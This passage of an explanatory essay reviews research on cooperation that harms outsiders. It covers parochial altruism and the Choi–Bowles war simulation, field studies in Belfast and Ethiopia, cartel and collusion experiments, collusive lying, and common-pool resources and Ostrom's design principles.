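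In a third experiment, run in a laboratory, Aaldering and Böhm tested which personality traits predict the use of each pool. Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2024) review this work together with the study by Thielmann and Böhm in *Personality Correlates of Out-Group Harm*. In these games, people high in social value orientation or Honesty-Humility cooperate more with insiders but do not harm outsiders when they can help their group peacefully. Several plausible predictors of harm did not predict it, including low Honesty-Humility and *social dominance orientation*, a preference for some groups to rank above others.

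Columbus and colleagues thought they had been looking at the wrong traits. They tested the *Dark Factor*, which is what unpleasant traits such as spitefulness, narcissism and psychopathy have in common. People with high scores pursue their own benefit while ignoring, accepting or enjoying the cost to others, and hold beliefs that justify doing so. In the first of two studies, 891 Democrats played the maximizing-difference game once against Republicans. On average, they kept 44 of their 100 units, gave 37 to the harmless pool and 19 to the harmful one.

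People high in Honesty-Humility gave more than others to the harmless pool and about the same amount to the harmful one. People high in the Dark Factor gave less to the harmless pool and more to the harmful one. A second, preregistered study used artificial groups and again found that the Dark Factor predicted harm, while Honesty-Humility predicted cooperation with insiders. The two studies had 1,584 participants in total. So the people who harmed outsiders for no gain tended to be less cooperative within their own group.

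The Dark Factor explained only about 2 per cent of the differences between people in how much harm they did, so most of those differences came from something the questionnaires didn't measure. In Columbus and colleagues' first study, among people with equal Dark Factor scores, those with more Honesty-Humility gave slightly more to the harmful pool. The researchers had not expected this, and the effect was weak, but it is a reason not to assume that people high in Honesty-Humility are harmless.

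Hostility may also depend more on the particular out-group than on a person's general character. The Max Planck Institute's *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025) describes five studies of more than 1,100 people, including football fans, American party supporters and members of indigenous communities in Ethiopia. The researchers separately measured how much people would give up to help another individual and how much they favoured their own group over others. Both affected behaviour in conflicts. The same person could be biased against one out-group and not another, and the bias depended mainly on how intense the person thought the conflict was. If so, a study that uses one meaningless out-group, such as a team of another colour, may miss people who are generous to nearly everyone but hostile to one group.

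### Wanting to harm and harming anyway

The evidence is mostly against the claim that cooperative people want to harm outsiders. When prosocial people could help their group without hurting anyone, they put no more into pools that harmed outsiders than proself people did. When helping insiders began to cost outsiders money, prosocial people cut back and proself people didn't.

It is harder to dismiss the other claim, that cooperative people do harm outsiders when the payoffs are set so that helping insiders harms others. In Barcelona, prosocial students spent more on a contest in which their group could gain only at the other's expense. Corr and colleagues' objection shows that the students may have meant no harm, but their spending lowered the other group's chance of winning the prize by the same amount either way.

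Aaldering and colleagues note that their results contrast with those from Barcelona and call for more research on when prosocial people will accept harm as collateral damage. Two differences between the games may matter. Prosocial participants in Aaldering's game could move their money to a pool that helped everyone, and they did, whereas the students in Barcelona could only fight or let their teammates down. Nobody seems to have tested the Barcelona contest with such a pool added. The harm was also different, because an outsider in Aaldering's game lost money, while an outsider in the contest lost part of her chance at a prize that nobody yet owned. If prosocial people mainly avoid causing losses, the contest may not have felt like harm to them.

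Prosociality can therefore raise or lower the total earnings of insiders and outsiders. Aaldering and colleagues combined the choices from their first two experiments into 38 sets of eight people and calculated what each set would have earned. Sets with more prosocial people earned more in total. In the Barcelona contest, each unit that prosocial students spent beyond what proself students spent reduced the eight players' total earnings by one unit.

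## Parochial altruism: the theory that generosity and hostility evolved together

The prosocial students in Barcelona were generous in the prisoner's dilemma and then fought hardest against the other group. Some evolutionary theorists think that generosity and hostility go together because they evolved together. They use the term *parochial altruism* for when the same person makes sacrifices for the in-group and is hostile to out-groups.

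Generosity and hostility both look unlikely to survive natural selection. Giving food to neighbours leaves less for one's own children, and being hostile to strangers risks injury and loses the chance to trade with them or get their help in a bad year. Charles Darwin thought that war might nonetheless favour groups whose members stood by one another. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, turned this idea into a computer simulation. Earlier models had assumed that groups fought, but in this one, wars break out only if enough people are hostile.

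### A world of twenty groups

The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults. Each adult carries two imaginary genes. One determines whether she is an altruist, and the other whether she is parochial or tolerant, which gives four types:

| Type | Pays into her group's public good | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant non-altruist | no | yes | no |
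| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial non-altruist | no | no | no |
| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |

Parochial non-altruists are hostile to other groups but won't risk their lives for their own. Everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist, and the other types first appear through rare mutations. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, list what happens in each generation:

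1. Each group meets another. The meeting is hostile with probability 1 − (share of tolerant people in one group × share of tolerant people in the other).
2. If the meeting is peaceful, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant person in the other group.
3. If it is hostile, war breaks out with probability *D*, the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore rarely fight.
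4. The group with more parochial altruists wins with probability ½ + ½*D*. Otherwise the war is a draw.
5. Each fighter on either side dies with probability 0.14. If one side wins, everyone left on the losing side, fighter or not, dies with probability 2.5 × *D*.
6. Children of couples from the winning group replace the dead on both sides.
7. Each group plays a public goods game. An altruist pays 0.01, which becomes 0.02 and is split among all 26 members, so she gets back less than 0.001.
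8. People with higher payoffs have more children. A child inherits each gene from either parent at random, and a quarter of each group then moves to other groups.

Choi and Bowles ran this cycle for 50,000 generations.

### One war in numbers

Suppose that a group called Hill has 18 parochial altruists and 8 tolerant non-altruists, and a group called River has 10 and 16. Their meeting is hostile with probability 1 − (8/26 × 16/26), or 0.81. The gap *D* is 18/26 − 10/26, or 0.31. The chance of war is therefore 0.81 × 0.31, or one in four. If war comes, Hill wins about 65 per cent of the time and the rest are draws. A draw kills about four fighters. These are the average numbers if Hill wins:

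| | Hill | River |
|---|---|---|
| Adults before the war | 26 | 26 |
| Fighters killed | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Others killed after the defeat | 0 | 18.9 |
| Survivors | 23.5 | 5.7 |
| Children of Hill couples who replace the dead | 2.5 | 20.3 |

Parochial altruists in Hill, the winning group, do worse than Hill's other members. Their share falls from 69 per cent before the war to 66 per cent among the survivors, because only fighters die on Hill's side. But across the two groups, the number of parochial altruists rises from 28 to about 30. The war kills between 10 and 11 of them, and between 12 and 13 of the children who replace the dead are parochial altruists, because most of Hill's parents are.

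Parochial altruism can therefore become less common within every group that wins and still spread through the population, but only if wars are frequent enough to offset that decline.

### Peaceful and warlike populations

Neither trait can spread alone in the simulation. Without parochial people there are no wars, so altruists lose 0.01 a generation and their group can't expand. Parochial people give up the gains from peaceful contact, and if there are no altruists, nobody fights and their hostility wins them nothing.

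Over the long run, the population spends most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful | Warlike |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruists | 4% | about 67% |
| Hostile meetings | 24% | about 75% |

Random events can tip the population from one state to the other, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most frequent when between 40 and 70 per cent of people are parochial altruists. Above 70 per cent, groups tend to be evenly matched and deter one another.

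In the warlike state, war kills 3.6 per cent of the population per generation. Choi and Bowles point out that estimates for early humans are more than three times as high, so their result doesn't require an implausible amount of killing. Some of their other assumptions also work against parochial altruism. In the model, people don't choose mates who resemble them, and a group can grow only by conquest.

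Other assumptions matter more. Larger groups or more migration make the groups more alike, which means fewer wars and fewer parochial altruists. The results also depend on how many of the losers die. Raising the death rate among fighters first increases deaths from war and then reduces them, because few parochial altruists survive to start another war. Choi and Bowles have no evidence that the two genes exist, and they claim only that such genes could have evolved together with war.

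### What the critics dispute

In *Parochial Altruism*, an editorial introducing ten new studies, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) accept that the theory is logically consistent if its assumptions about the frequency, brutality and structure of early wars are right. They describe the evidence for those assumptions as mixed.

Rusch (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, identifies two problems in interpreting models of this kind. First, fighting may benefit the fighter herself. In the example above, a tolerant non-altruist in River has about a 12.5 per cent chance of dying in the meeting with Hill. If she were a parochial altruist, the gap between the groups would be smaller, so war would be less likely and defeat less deadly. Her risk would fall to about 11.2 per cent even though she would have to fight, so judged by survival alone, fighting would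 be in her own interest. A tolerant non-altruist in Hill, however, would raise her risk from zero to about 4 per cent by becoming a fighter. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that fighters share in the benefits of winning, but report that the added danger far outweighs those benefits in their simulations.

Second, the assumptions about war may make group members close relatives. After Hill's victory, about 20 of River's 26 people are children of Hill couples, and many could be siblings or cousins. If they later fight for River, they are partly protecting their family, so ordinary selection for helping relatives could explain why they fight. Choi and Bowles think this matters little, because groups are large, mating within them is random and a quarter of each group moves away every generation.

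The simulation also treats war as a contest between two sides that differ only in strength. De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict: origins, dynamics and consequences across taxa*, separate conflicts over something both groups want from those in which one group attacks to take what the other owns. They write that game theory and observations of social vertebrates both suggest that defenders are usually strong enough to avoid defeat. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, the stronger side wins at least half of all wars, and a defeat can kill most of the losers. If attacks usually fail, wars would spread parochial altruism more slowly than the simulation implies.

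Attackers and defenders also fight for different reasons, many of which involve no hatred. De Dreu and Triki list expected loot, status among one's own people, concern for insiders, feelings about outsiders and fear of being attacked. Among the Turkana of East Africa, men who organise cattle raids recruit reluctant neighbours by promising them a share of the animals. A raider who joins for the cattle and a defender who only wants to be left alone both add to their group's fighting strength, just as a parochial altruist would.

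War may not be needed to explain favouritism either. In some other simulations, agents who cooperate only with their own group come to dominate by taking help from agents who cooperate with everyone and giving none back. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two further explanations for human cooperation, that people needed help raising children or finding food.

### Does the theory describe living people?

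Yamagishi and Mifune's *Parochial altruism* (2016) compared three of the theory's predictions with laboratory evidence. First, if groups prevailed because their members sacrificed themselves, people should cooperate with insiders unconditionally. The experiments did not support this, which fits the earlier finding that favouritism grows when both partners know they share a group. Second, people should pay to attack outsiders who haven't provoked them, even when they gain nothing by it. The evidence was mostly against this, though Rusch and colleagues count the students in Lausanne who harmed defenceless victims as some of the first evidence for it. Third, the people who cooperate most with insiders should also be the most aggressive. The evidence for this was mixed.

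Much of the disagreement comes from using one term for both the weak kind (a lack of goodwill towards outsiders) and the strong kind (ill will towards them) that Böhm distinguishes. Experiments have found a great deal of the weak kind. Choi and Bowles's parochial altruists are the strong kind, since they break off peaceful contact with outsiders and kill them. Evidence that people favour insiders therefore does little to support the theory.

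Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in support of the theory. An observer watched one person decide how much to give another and could then pay to reduce the giver's earnings by three times the amount the observer spent. When the victim of a stingy giver belonged to the observer's own language group, observers punished givers from another language group more heavily than givers from their own. Choi and Bowles point out that such punishment improves the position of the observer's group relative to the other group.

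But observers also protected victims who belonged to their own group much more than other victims, whichever group the giver came from. Protectiveness towards insiders would explain this without any hostility to outsiders. And since the observers were responding to an offence, the experiment can't show whether they would have hurt outsiders who had done nothing wrong.

Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find it implausible that the theory describes genetic evolution. They think it might still describe how people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. Researchers can test this version by comparing people who have lived through different amounts of conflict. If it is right, conflict should make people both more generous to insiders and more biased against outsiders.

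### Cooperation after war

Böhm and colleagues consider it well established that people exposed to conflict help insiders more. In Burundi, those who had suffered most in the conflict between Hutus and Tutsis were more likely to give money to an anonymous member of their community. During Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006, elderly Israelis were more likely to reject unfair offers and returned more money to people who had trusted them with a lot, but their opening offers did not change.

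It is less clear that war makes people hostile to the enemy. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, object that none of these experiments paired people from the two sides of the actual conflict. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, where teenagers exposed to war shared more equally with insiders, the outsiders were children from another school. Some of the Burundian recipients may not have belonged to the giver's ethnic group.

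Silva and Mace ran two field experiments with Catholics and Protestants in Belfast to test whether conflict increases help to insiders and reduces help to outsiders. They draw this prediction from Choi and Bowles's model and a later one by García and van den Bergh. In the first experiment, residents who had received £5 for answering a questionnaire could give some or all of it to a Catholic primary school, a Protestant one or the charity Save the Children. Each person heard about only one of the three. In the second, researchers left 832 stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented charities called CatholicAID, ProtestantAID and CancerAID, and counted how many of the letters passers-by posted.

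| | Neutral charity | In-group | Out-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave money | 76.6% | 76.1% | 51.5% |
| Letters posted | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.3% |

People gave no more to their own group's school than to the neutral charity, so the entire gap in donations came from giving less to the other side. Most laboratory studies of favouritism found the reverse. Save the Children may be an unusually attractive baseline, but the pattern was similar with CancerAID, which nobody could have known.

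Residents who felt most threatened by the other side, or had suffered most from sectarian attacks, had a 20 per cent chance of giving to the other side's school, compared with 64 per cent for the least threatened. Threat made no measurable difference to how much people helped their own side. Income mattered more for that, with wealthier people giving more. The people who had experienced the most conflict were therefore less generous to outsiders but no more generous to insiders, which is only half of what the theory predicts. They also withheld help from outsiders rather than actively harming them.

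Silva and Mace could not tell whether threat had caused the difference, since people who feel threatened may differ in other ways. They were able to run a better test after December 2012, when Belfast City Council voted to stop flying the Union flag year-round and months of violence followed, including riots. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, repeated the donation experiment during the riots and again a few months later, in two neighbourhoods where they had run it before.

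Donations fell by about £1 during the riots. The largest drop, £1.23, was in gifts to people's own schools, although it fell just short of statistical significance. Giving to both sides' schools then began to recover. The theory predicts that giving to insiders would rise during the riots. However, only 49 people took part before the riots, so about 16 faced each of the three choices. A flag dispute is also very different from the wars of conquest in the simulation, and donations to a primary school would not help either side win it.

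The Nyangatom, a small society in Ethiopia, regularly fight neighbouring peoples, and the fighting is often deadly. This is closer to the conflict the theory describes. The five studies by Böhm and colleagues, which also covered football fans and party supporters, included 61 Nyangatom from the border and 50 from the interior, several days' walk from any enemy. In the previous six months, 54 per cent of the border group had been involved in violent conflict, compared with 16 per cent of the interior group.

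The researchers measured generosity by having participants divide money between themselves and another Nyangatom. They measured bias by having participants divide money between a Nyangatom and a member of a hostile group, with none of it going to themselves. People at the border were more generous to other Nyangatom (*d* = 0.40) but no more biased. Across both places, 100 of the 111 participants were "weakly parochial", which roughly means that they got as much as they could for the insider and didn't give up any of the insider's money to make the outsider worse off.

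Böhm and colleagues suggest that people in the interior may have seen the conflict as just as intense, even though they fought less. Their American participants were slightly more biased in conflicts they considered more intense, but no more generous to insiders, so conflict seems to affect generosity and bias separately. Ross and Pisor (2025), in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, also conclude that parochial altruism is far from universal. They think people are less likely to turn against other groups when they don't feel that their own is treated unfairly.

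The studies by Böhm and colleagues also show how often generosity and bias occur in the same person. In the German and American samples, people who were more generous to insiders tended to be less biased against outsiders, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. There was no correlation among the Nyangatom, perhaps because nearly all of them were equally biased. Across all five studies, 43 per cent of the measurements were of people who were generous and treated both groups alike, and 14 per cent were of people who were generous and weakly parochial. At most 6 per cent could have been of people who were generous and would pay to hurt outsiders, the type that fights the wars in Choi and Bowles's simulation.

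## Collusion: cooperation among sellers at the buyers' expense

Very few people in these studies would pay to make outsiders worse off, but outsiders can lose a lot to people who wish them no harm. *Collusion*, for example, is cooperation among parties who are meant to compete, and it harms the people the competition protects. When two bakers agree to charge more for bread, they may have nothing against their customers, but the customers pay the higher price without having any part in the agreement.

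### Two sellers and ten buyers

Suppose Ann and Ben sell identical lamps that cost them nothing to make. Ten buyers want one lamp each and will pay up to €10. Ann and Ben each set a price of €10 or €6 without knowing what the other will charge. All ten buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are the same.

| Ann's price | Ben's price | Ann's profit | Ben's profit | Buyers' loss, compared with paying €6 |
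|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €10 | €50 | €50 | €40 |
| €6 | €10 | €60 | 0 | 0 |
| €10 | €6 | 0 | €60 | 0 |
| €6 | €6 | €30 | €30 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller earns more by charging €6 whatever the other charges, yet both earn more if both charge €10 than if both charge €6.

An agreement to charge €10 solves the two sellers' dilemma and raises their joint profit by €40, which is the amount the buyers lose. If either seller breaks the agreement by undercutting the other, all ten buyers avoid this loss.

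In this market, collusion only moves money from buyers to sellers. That changes if five poorer buyers, who will pay at most €7, join the market. If both sellers charge €6, all fifteen people buy a lamp and the sellers earn €45 each. If both charge €10, the five poorer buyers go without and the sellers earn €50 each. Collusion now gains the sellers €10 in total and costs the buyers €45, because the first ten each pay €4 more and the other five each lose a lamp worth €1 more to them than the €6 price. The sellers still face a prisoner's dilemma, since one who charged €6 while the other charged €10 would earn €90, but buyers and sellers together are €35 better off if the sellers fail to cooperate.

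### How many sellers can keep prices up

Ann and Ben can't sue each other for breaking an illegal agreement. But sellers usually meet again, and a cartel can last without a contract if each seller expects rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. Economists have used laboratory markets to study when this works for over half a century, and some now use language-model agents as the sellers.

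Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, ran markets much like the one above, with two, four, six or eight students acting as sellers. In each round, every seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. The seller with the lowest price supplied all 300 buyers, and sellers who tied shared the profit. Sellers had no production costs. Each market ran for at least 20 rounds, and from round 20 on, each round had a five in six chance of being followed by another.

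With these rules, sellers who have reached round 20 can expect about six more rounds, counting the current one. If two sellers both charge 100, each earns 15,000 units a round, or about 90,000 over six rounds. A seller who drops to 99 takes the whole market and earns 29,700 once, but then gets almost nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices for good. Colluding is clearly worth more. With eight sellers, each one's share is only 3,750 a round, or 22,500 over six rounds, so undercutting pays better. In general, *n* selfish sellers can keep a high price only if

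chance of another round ≥ (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

The threshold is one half for two sellers, three quarters for four, five sixths for six and seven eighths for eight. At a chance of five in six, markets of two or four sellers should be able to collude, markets of six are on the borderline, and markets of eight should be unable to.

Each market played one phase without communication. In a second phase, the sellers could exchange typed messages for one minute before setting their prices. The table shows the average price that buyers paid in each phase, leaving out the first five rounds.

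| Sellers | Price without talk | Price with talk | Rounds with talk at a price of 99 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 77% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 53% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 36% |

Without communication, only pairs of sellers kept the price well above zero, and even they almost never reached 99 or 100. By the calculation above, four sellers had good reason to collude, but they still charged close to zero. The calculation shows that a high price can last once every seller expects it to, but not how sellers come to expect it.

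Other experiments have also found that collusion is harder with more sellers. Huck, Normann and Oechssler, who compared markets of two to five sellers in 2004, concluded that "two are few and four are many". Their sellers chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the price fell as total output rose, so colluding meant holding output back. The difference between two sellers and three is less clear. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites work by Waichman and others in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant when the sellers were managers.

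Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had sellers choose quantities for 1,200 rounds. Markets with two sellers gradually became collusive, as in an earlier experiment of the same length, but no market with four sellers became permanently collusive. On average, the four-seller markets produced more than theory predicts for selfish sellers, which was good for buyers.

Comparing prices across experiments with different rules is risky, so in *How Much Collusion. A Meta-Analysis On Oligopoly Experiments*, Engel converted the results of more than 100 papers, covering some 700 settings, to a common scale. The scale runs from the competitive outcome to the one that earns the sellers the most together. Fonseca and Normann's prices already fit it, since competition would drive the price to 0 and a perfect cartel would charge 100. Most features of the settings made a statistically significant difference in Engel's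 data, and many changed one another's effects, so the number of sellers alone doesn't determine how much they collude. Experimenters who add sellers to a market usually also reduce each seller's share, while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

### What talk adds

In theory, talking should do little to help sellers keep prices high, because nobody can enforce their promises to one another and their incentives are the same before and after a conversation. Even so, competition law in most countries prohibits sellers from discussing prices, but usually not from arriving at the same high price without communicating.

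The experiment supports the lawyers. Prices rose in all 24 of Fonseca and Normann's markets once the sellers could talk. Even eight sellers, who should have been unable to collude, charged more on average than two sellers who couldn't talk. But the results varied widely between markets. When six sellers could talk, prices were 99 or 100 in about half of the rounds and 0 or 1 in about a fifth. Cartels that broke down rarely recovered. After a round with a price below 99, groups of four sellers returned to 100 in the next round 9 per cent of the time, and groups of eight did so 1 per cent of the time.

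The price rise was largest in markets of four, at 75 units, compared with 43 for two sellers and 54 for eight. Two sellers could already do fairly well without talking, and eight found it hard to keep cooperating even when they talked. There were only six markets of each size, and the difference between markets of two and four fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Markets of six and eight did not differ reliably from markets of two.

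If the pattern is real, it affects where we should expect to find cartels. Suppose that talking about prices carries an expected fine equivalent to 50 units of price. Many pairs would then stand to lose more than they gain by talking, while most groups of four would still talk. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) argue more generally in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that sellers who can easily keep prices high without talking have less reason to form a cartel. This may be one reason why studies of detected cartels find no simple link between the number of firms in an industry and price fixing. Another is that these studies miss the cartels that escape detection.

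Prices may also stay high after sellers stop talking. Fonseca and Normann reversed the order of the phases in six other markets of four sellers. These sellers charged 89 on average while they could talk and 67 after the experimenters closed the chat. Sellers who hadn't yet talked charged 6. Practice can't explain the high price after the chat closed, because groups that never talked in either phase charged about 3 in the first and 6 in the second. Courts sometimes estimate how much a cartel overcharged by comparing its price with the price after its discovery. Here that method would give an overcharge of 22 units, while a comparison with the price without any cartel gives about 83.

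### What sellers say to one another

A document in a wood pulp case that the European Commission decided in 1985 recorded an offer from Finncell, which sold pulp for Finnish producers, to ENCE, the leading Spanish producer. Finncell would respect ENCE's dominance in Spain if ENCE raised its prices elsewhere. If Finncell heard of prices below $360, it would reconsider its sales in Spain.

Cooper and Kühn (2014) quote this offer in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* as a typical cartel message because it combines a promise with a threat. In an experiment with 346 students, they tested which kinds of message work. The students played 20 rounds, each with a new partner. Each round had two periods, and each player chose Low, Medium or High in each period. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to play High, and Ben keeps his word in the first period. Ann's total payoff depends on whether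 she keeps hers and on what they both play in the second period.

| Ann's first choice | What both play next | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 60 + 120 = 180 |
| Medium | High | 114 + 120 = 234 |
| Medium | Medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Medium | Low | 114 + 30 = 144 |

Ann does better by cheating unless Ben responds harshly, with Low. But Low also leaves Ben with 30 instead of 120, so Ann might doubt that he will choose it.

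Students could not communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth, 86 per cent chose Low in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then let some students propose only a pair of choices for the first period, while others could also propose, from a menu, what to do next if either player broke the agreement. In both groups, students chose High much more often at first, but then less and less. The menu included a punishment harsh enough to deter players from breaking the agreement, but students who used the menu seldom proposed it.

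Free typed conversation before the first period worked much better. Pairs almost always reached an agreement, and although cheating rose for several rounds, 72 per cent of students chose High in the last round. Cooper and Kühn had two assistants sort every conversation by content. Students who received an explicit threat that cheating would lead to Low were an estimated 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Receiving a promise or an appeal to mutual benefit had no clear effect. Students made such appeals in 30 per cent of conversations, but explicit threats in only 14 per cent.

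Students who sent a promise were 19 points less likely to cheat, and those who sent an explicit threat were 40 points less likely. We can't conclude that sending these messages made students more honest, since those who already meant to keep the agreement may have been more willing to send them.

The fourth group could also talk between the two periods. In theory this should have ruined collusion, because a pair that can talk after one of them has cheated has every reason to make up and play High, so the threat of punishment is not credible. Victims did forgive more often in this group, with about 65 per cent still playing High after a partner had cheated, compared with 45 per cent in the group that could talk only at the start. Yet collusion was higher than in any other group and never declined, even in rounds when cheaters earned 35 units more on average than people who kept their word.

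In the second conversation, victims could rebuke the players who had cheated them. They did so in 57 per cent of the cases where one player had cheated, and cheaters apologised in 48 per cent. Students seem to have disliked being rebuked enough to give up the money they could have made by cheating. This is ordinary decency towards a partner, but in a real market it would keep prices high, because customers would not be in the conversation to complain.

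The students didn't know they were playing a pricing game. They saw letters instead of Low, Medium and High, and there were no buyers. Cooper and Kühn note that their findings should also apply to cooperation that benefits society, such as teamwork or paying for a local public good.

Two later experiments suggest that the effect of sellers' communication on prices depends on what they say. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) found that sellers raised prices only slightly when they exchanged hard (verifiable) information, but substantially when they exchanged soft (unverifiable) information. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* used machine learning to sort sellers' chats by topic. Sellers talked less openly about fixing prices when they faced sanctions. Prices were lower when the talk was less open, so vague hints don't seem to fully replace an explicit agreement.

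### When a real person pays

Fonseca and Normann told the students in their experiment that they represented firms, but a computer program simulated the 300 buyers. When students fixed prices, the extra money came from the experimenters' budget rather than from real buyers. The high prices show that people can cooperate as sellers, but the experiment didn't test whether they still would if they saw who was paying.

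If Ben charges €10 and Ann matches him instead of undercutting him, she gives up €10, Ben gains €50 and the ten original buyers lose €40. If she values a euro of Ben's at half a euro of her own and ignores the buyers, matching him is worth €25 − €10 = €15 to her, so she keeps to the price agreement. If she gives the buyers the same weight as Ben, matching him is worth €25 − €20 − €10 = −€5 to her, so she undercuts him, as a selfish seller would.

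*Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018) sets out two opposite predictions about what happens when colluders know they are harming others. If people care about everyone's payoffs, collusion should become harder to sustain. But sociological theories of ties within groups imply that two people may stick together more firmly when an outsider would gain if they stopped cooperating.

The experiment by Engel and Zhurakhovska supports the first prediction, since harm to an outsider made insiders less willing to cooperate. They designed it to resemble a market in which sellers compete on price. In *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*, Zhurakhovska (2014) explains that a player may defect to spare the outsider, or because she expects the other player to do so and doesn't want to be the only one cooperating. The experimenters therefore asked players what they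 expected the other to do. After allowing for these expectations, players still cooperated less when the outsider stood to lose, even though the outsider could do nothing for them, and a fairly small harm was enough to have this effect.

However, the insiders in that game were strangers who met once, so they owed each other little. Cartel members may have known one another for years, and in the pricing experiments even a minute of typed conversation had a large effect. People who have made promises to one another could easily show less restraint towards outsiders.

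In the game in *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, the third party could lose only if both players cooperated, just as Ann and Ben's buyers lose only if neither seller cuts the price. Guilt-averse women were the group that held back from cooperating, and they did so whether or not they knew personal details about the other player. This suggests that knowing a little about the other player does not remove concern for the third party, although knowing a few personal details is far less than having a working relationship.

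In another set of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, however, the overall cooperation rate was the same whether a third party lost, gained or was unaffected. Prosocial players cooperated more when this helped the third party but did not defect more when defecting would have helped it. In one version of their paper on public goods, Engel and Rockenbach report that effects on bystanders made almost no difference unless the players had formed an explicit norm about how much to give.

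Distance from the victim may also matter, and a seller's customers are usually more like the outsiders Delaney and Jacobson put in another room than like those in the same session. Judging by these experiments, some people will probably hold back from a profitable agreement if it visibly costs someone else money. The experiments are much weaker evidence that such restraint would make a cartel collapse. Restraint by a minority of sellers may not help much when a market has only two or three firms and those who join tend to be the willing ones.

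### Lying together

People can also cooperate at others' expense by deceiving them. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had pairs of people roll dice. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number to player B, who then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, both players were paid that amount. A could therefore claim a 6 whatever he rolled, and B could claim to have rolled the same.

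Honest pairs should match one time in six. According to *Collaboration study shows people lie more when colluding* (2015), a news report on the experiment, pairs reported matches in more than four rounds out of five. Some pairs claimed a match every time, though an honest pair would match ten times in a row only about once in 60 million attempts. The pairs also reported more high matches than chance would produce, which suggests that player A was often lying as well as player B.

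People lied more when both players stood to profit from a match than when they rolled alone or when only one of the two would profit. Weisel and Shalvi see the task as a clash between two moral norms, honesty and working together. A player who reports her actual roll is honest but costs her partner money, and many people seem to have felt that helping their partner mattered more.

The players were not cooperating in the sense that applies to the games above, because neither gave up money to help the other. A liar gained as much as her partner did and gave up nothing, except perhaps her honesty. The loss fell on the experimenters' budget, which is even harder to picture as a victim than a cartel's customers. Weisel and Shalvi did not test whether pairs would lie less if the money came from a person they could see. The bystander experiments suggest that some would, but others might still lie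 because a partner who has just reported a 6 is waiting for their answer.

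## Boundaries: shared resources that last by keeping others out

A cartel's customers would be better off if the sellers stopped cooperating, but outsiders might not gain if a village stopped cooperating to keep them off its fishing ground, because the fish might then run out for everyone. Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems are *common-pool resources*, meaning that use depletes them and keeping people out is hard.

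### Why restraint needs a limit on users

Suppose ten boats fish a bay that can hold at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. Each year, before the boats take their catch, the stock grows by

growth = 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock ÷ 1,000)

The fish stock grows fastest when it is half the size the bay can support. At 500 tonnes it grows by 100 tonnes a year, so the ten boats can take 10 tonnes each a year indefinitely. Any one of them would gain by taking more, but all ten would lose from the smaller stock, so leaving a fish in the water is like contributing to the pool in a public goods game.

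Now two boats arrive from another harbour and take 15 tonnes each a year. The total catch rises to 130 tonnes a year, so the stock shrinks. A smaller stock grows more slowly, and the fish run out in the eleventh year. The ten locals could prevent this by cutting their own catch to 7 tonnes each, but they would be giving up fish to make room for the visitors' catch, and a healthy bay might attract a third visitor. The table shows roughly what everyone catches over 20 years, in tonnes.

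| | Ten local boats | Two visiting boats | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visitors fish freely | 1,050 | 315 | 1,365 |
| The locals keep the visitors out | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All twelve share a limit of 100 tonnes a year | 1,667 | 333 | 2,000 |

Keeping the visitors out saves the fish, but so does letting them in under a shared limit, and the visitors then catch more than they would by fishing freely. The fish need a limit on the total catch, whoever takes it. Some exclusion is still necessary, since the limit fails if a thirteenth boat can ignore it. But the arithmetic doesn't determine which twelve boats should be allowed to fish.

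### Ostrom's design principles

Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that the users of such resources could not organise themselves, and recommended government control or private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disagreed. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she drew on a large collection of case studies and found that the systems that had lasted differed in their specific rules but shared some general features. She listed eight of these as *design principles*.

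Her first principle is that both a resource and the group of people with the right to use it need clearly defined boundaries. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, recommended splitting this principle in two. Principle 1A requires a clear line between legitimate users and everyone else, and 1B a clear line around the resource. A village may know exactly who its members are but not where its forest ends, or it may have a well-mapped forest that anybody may enter.

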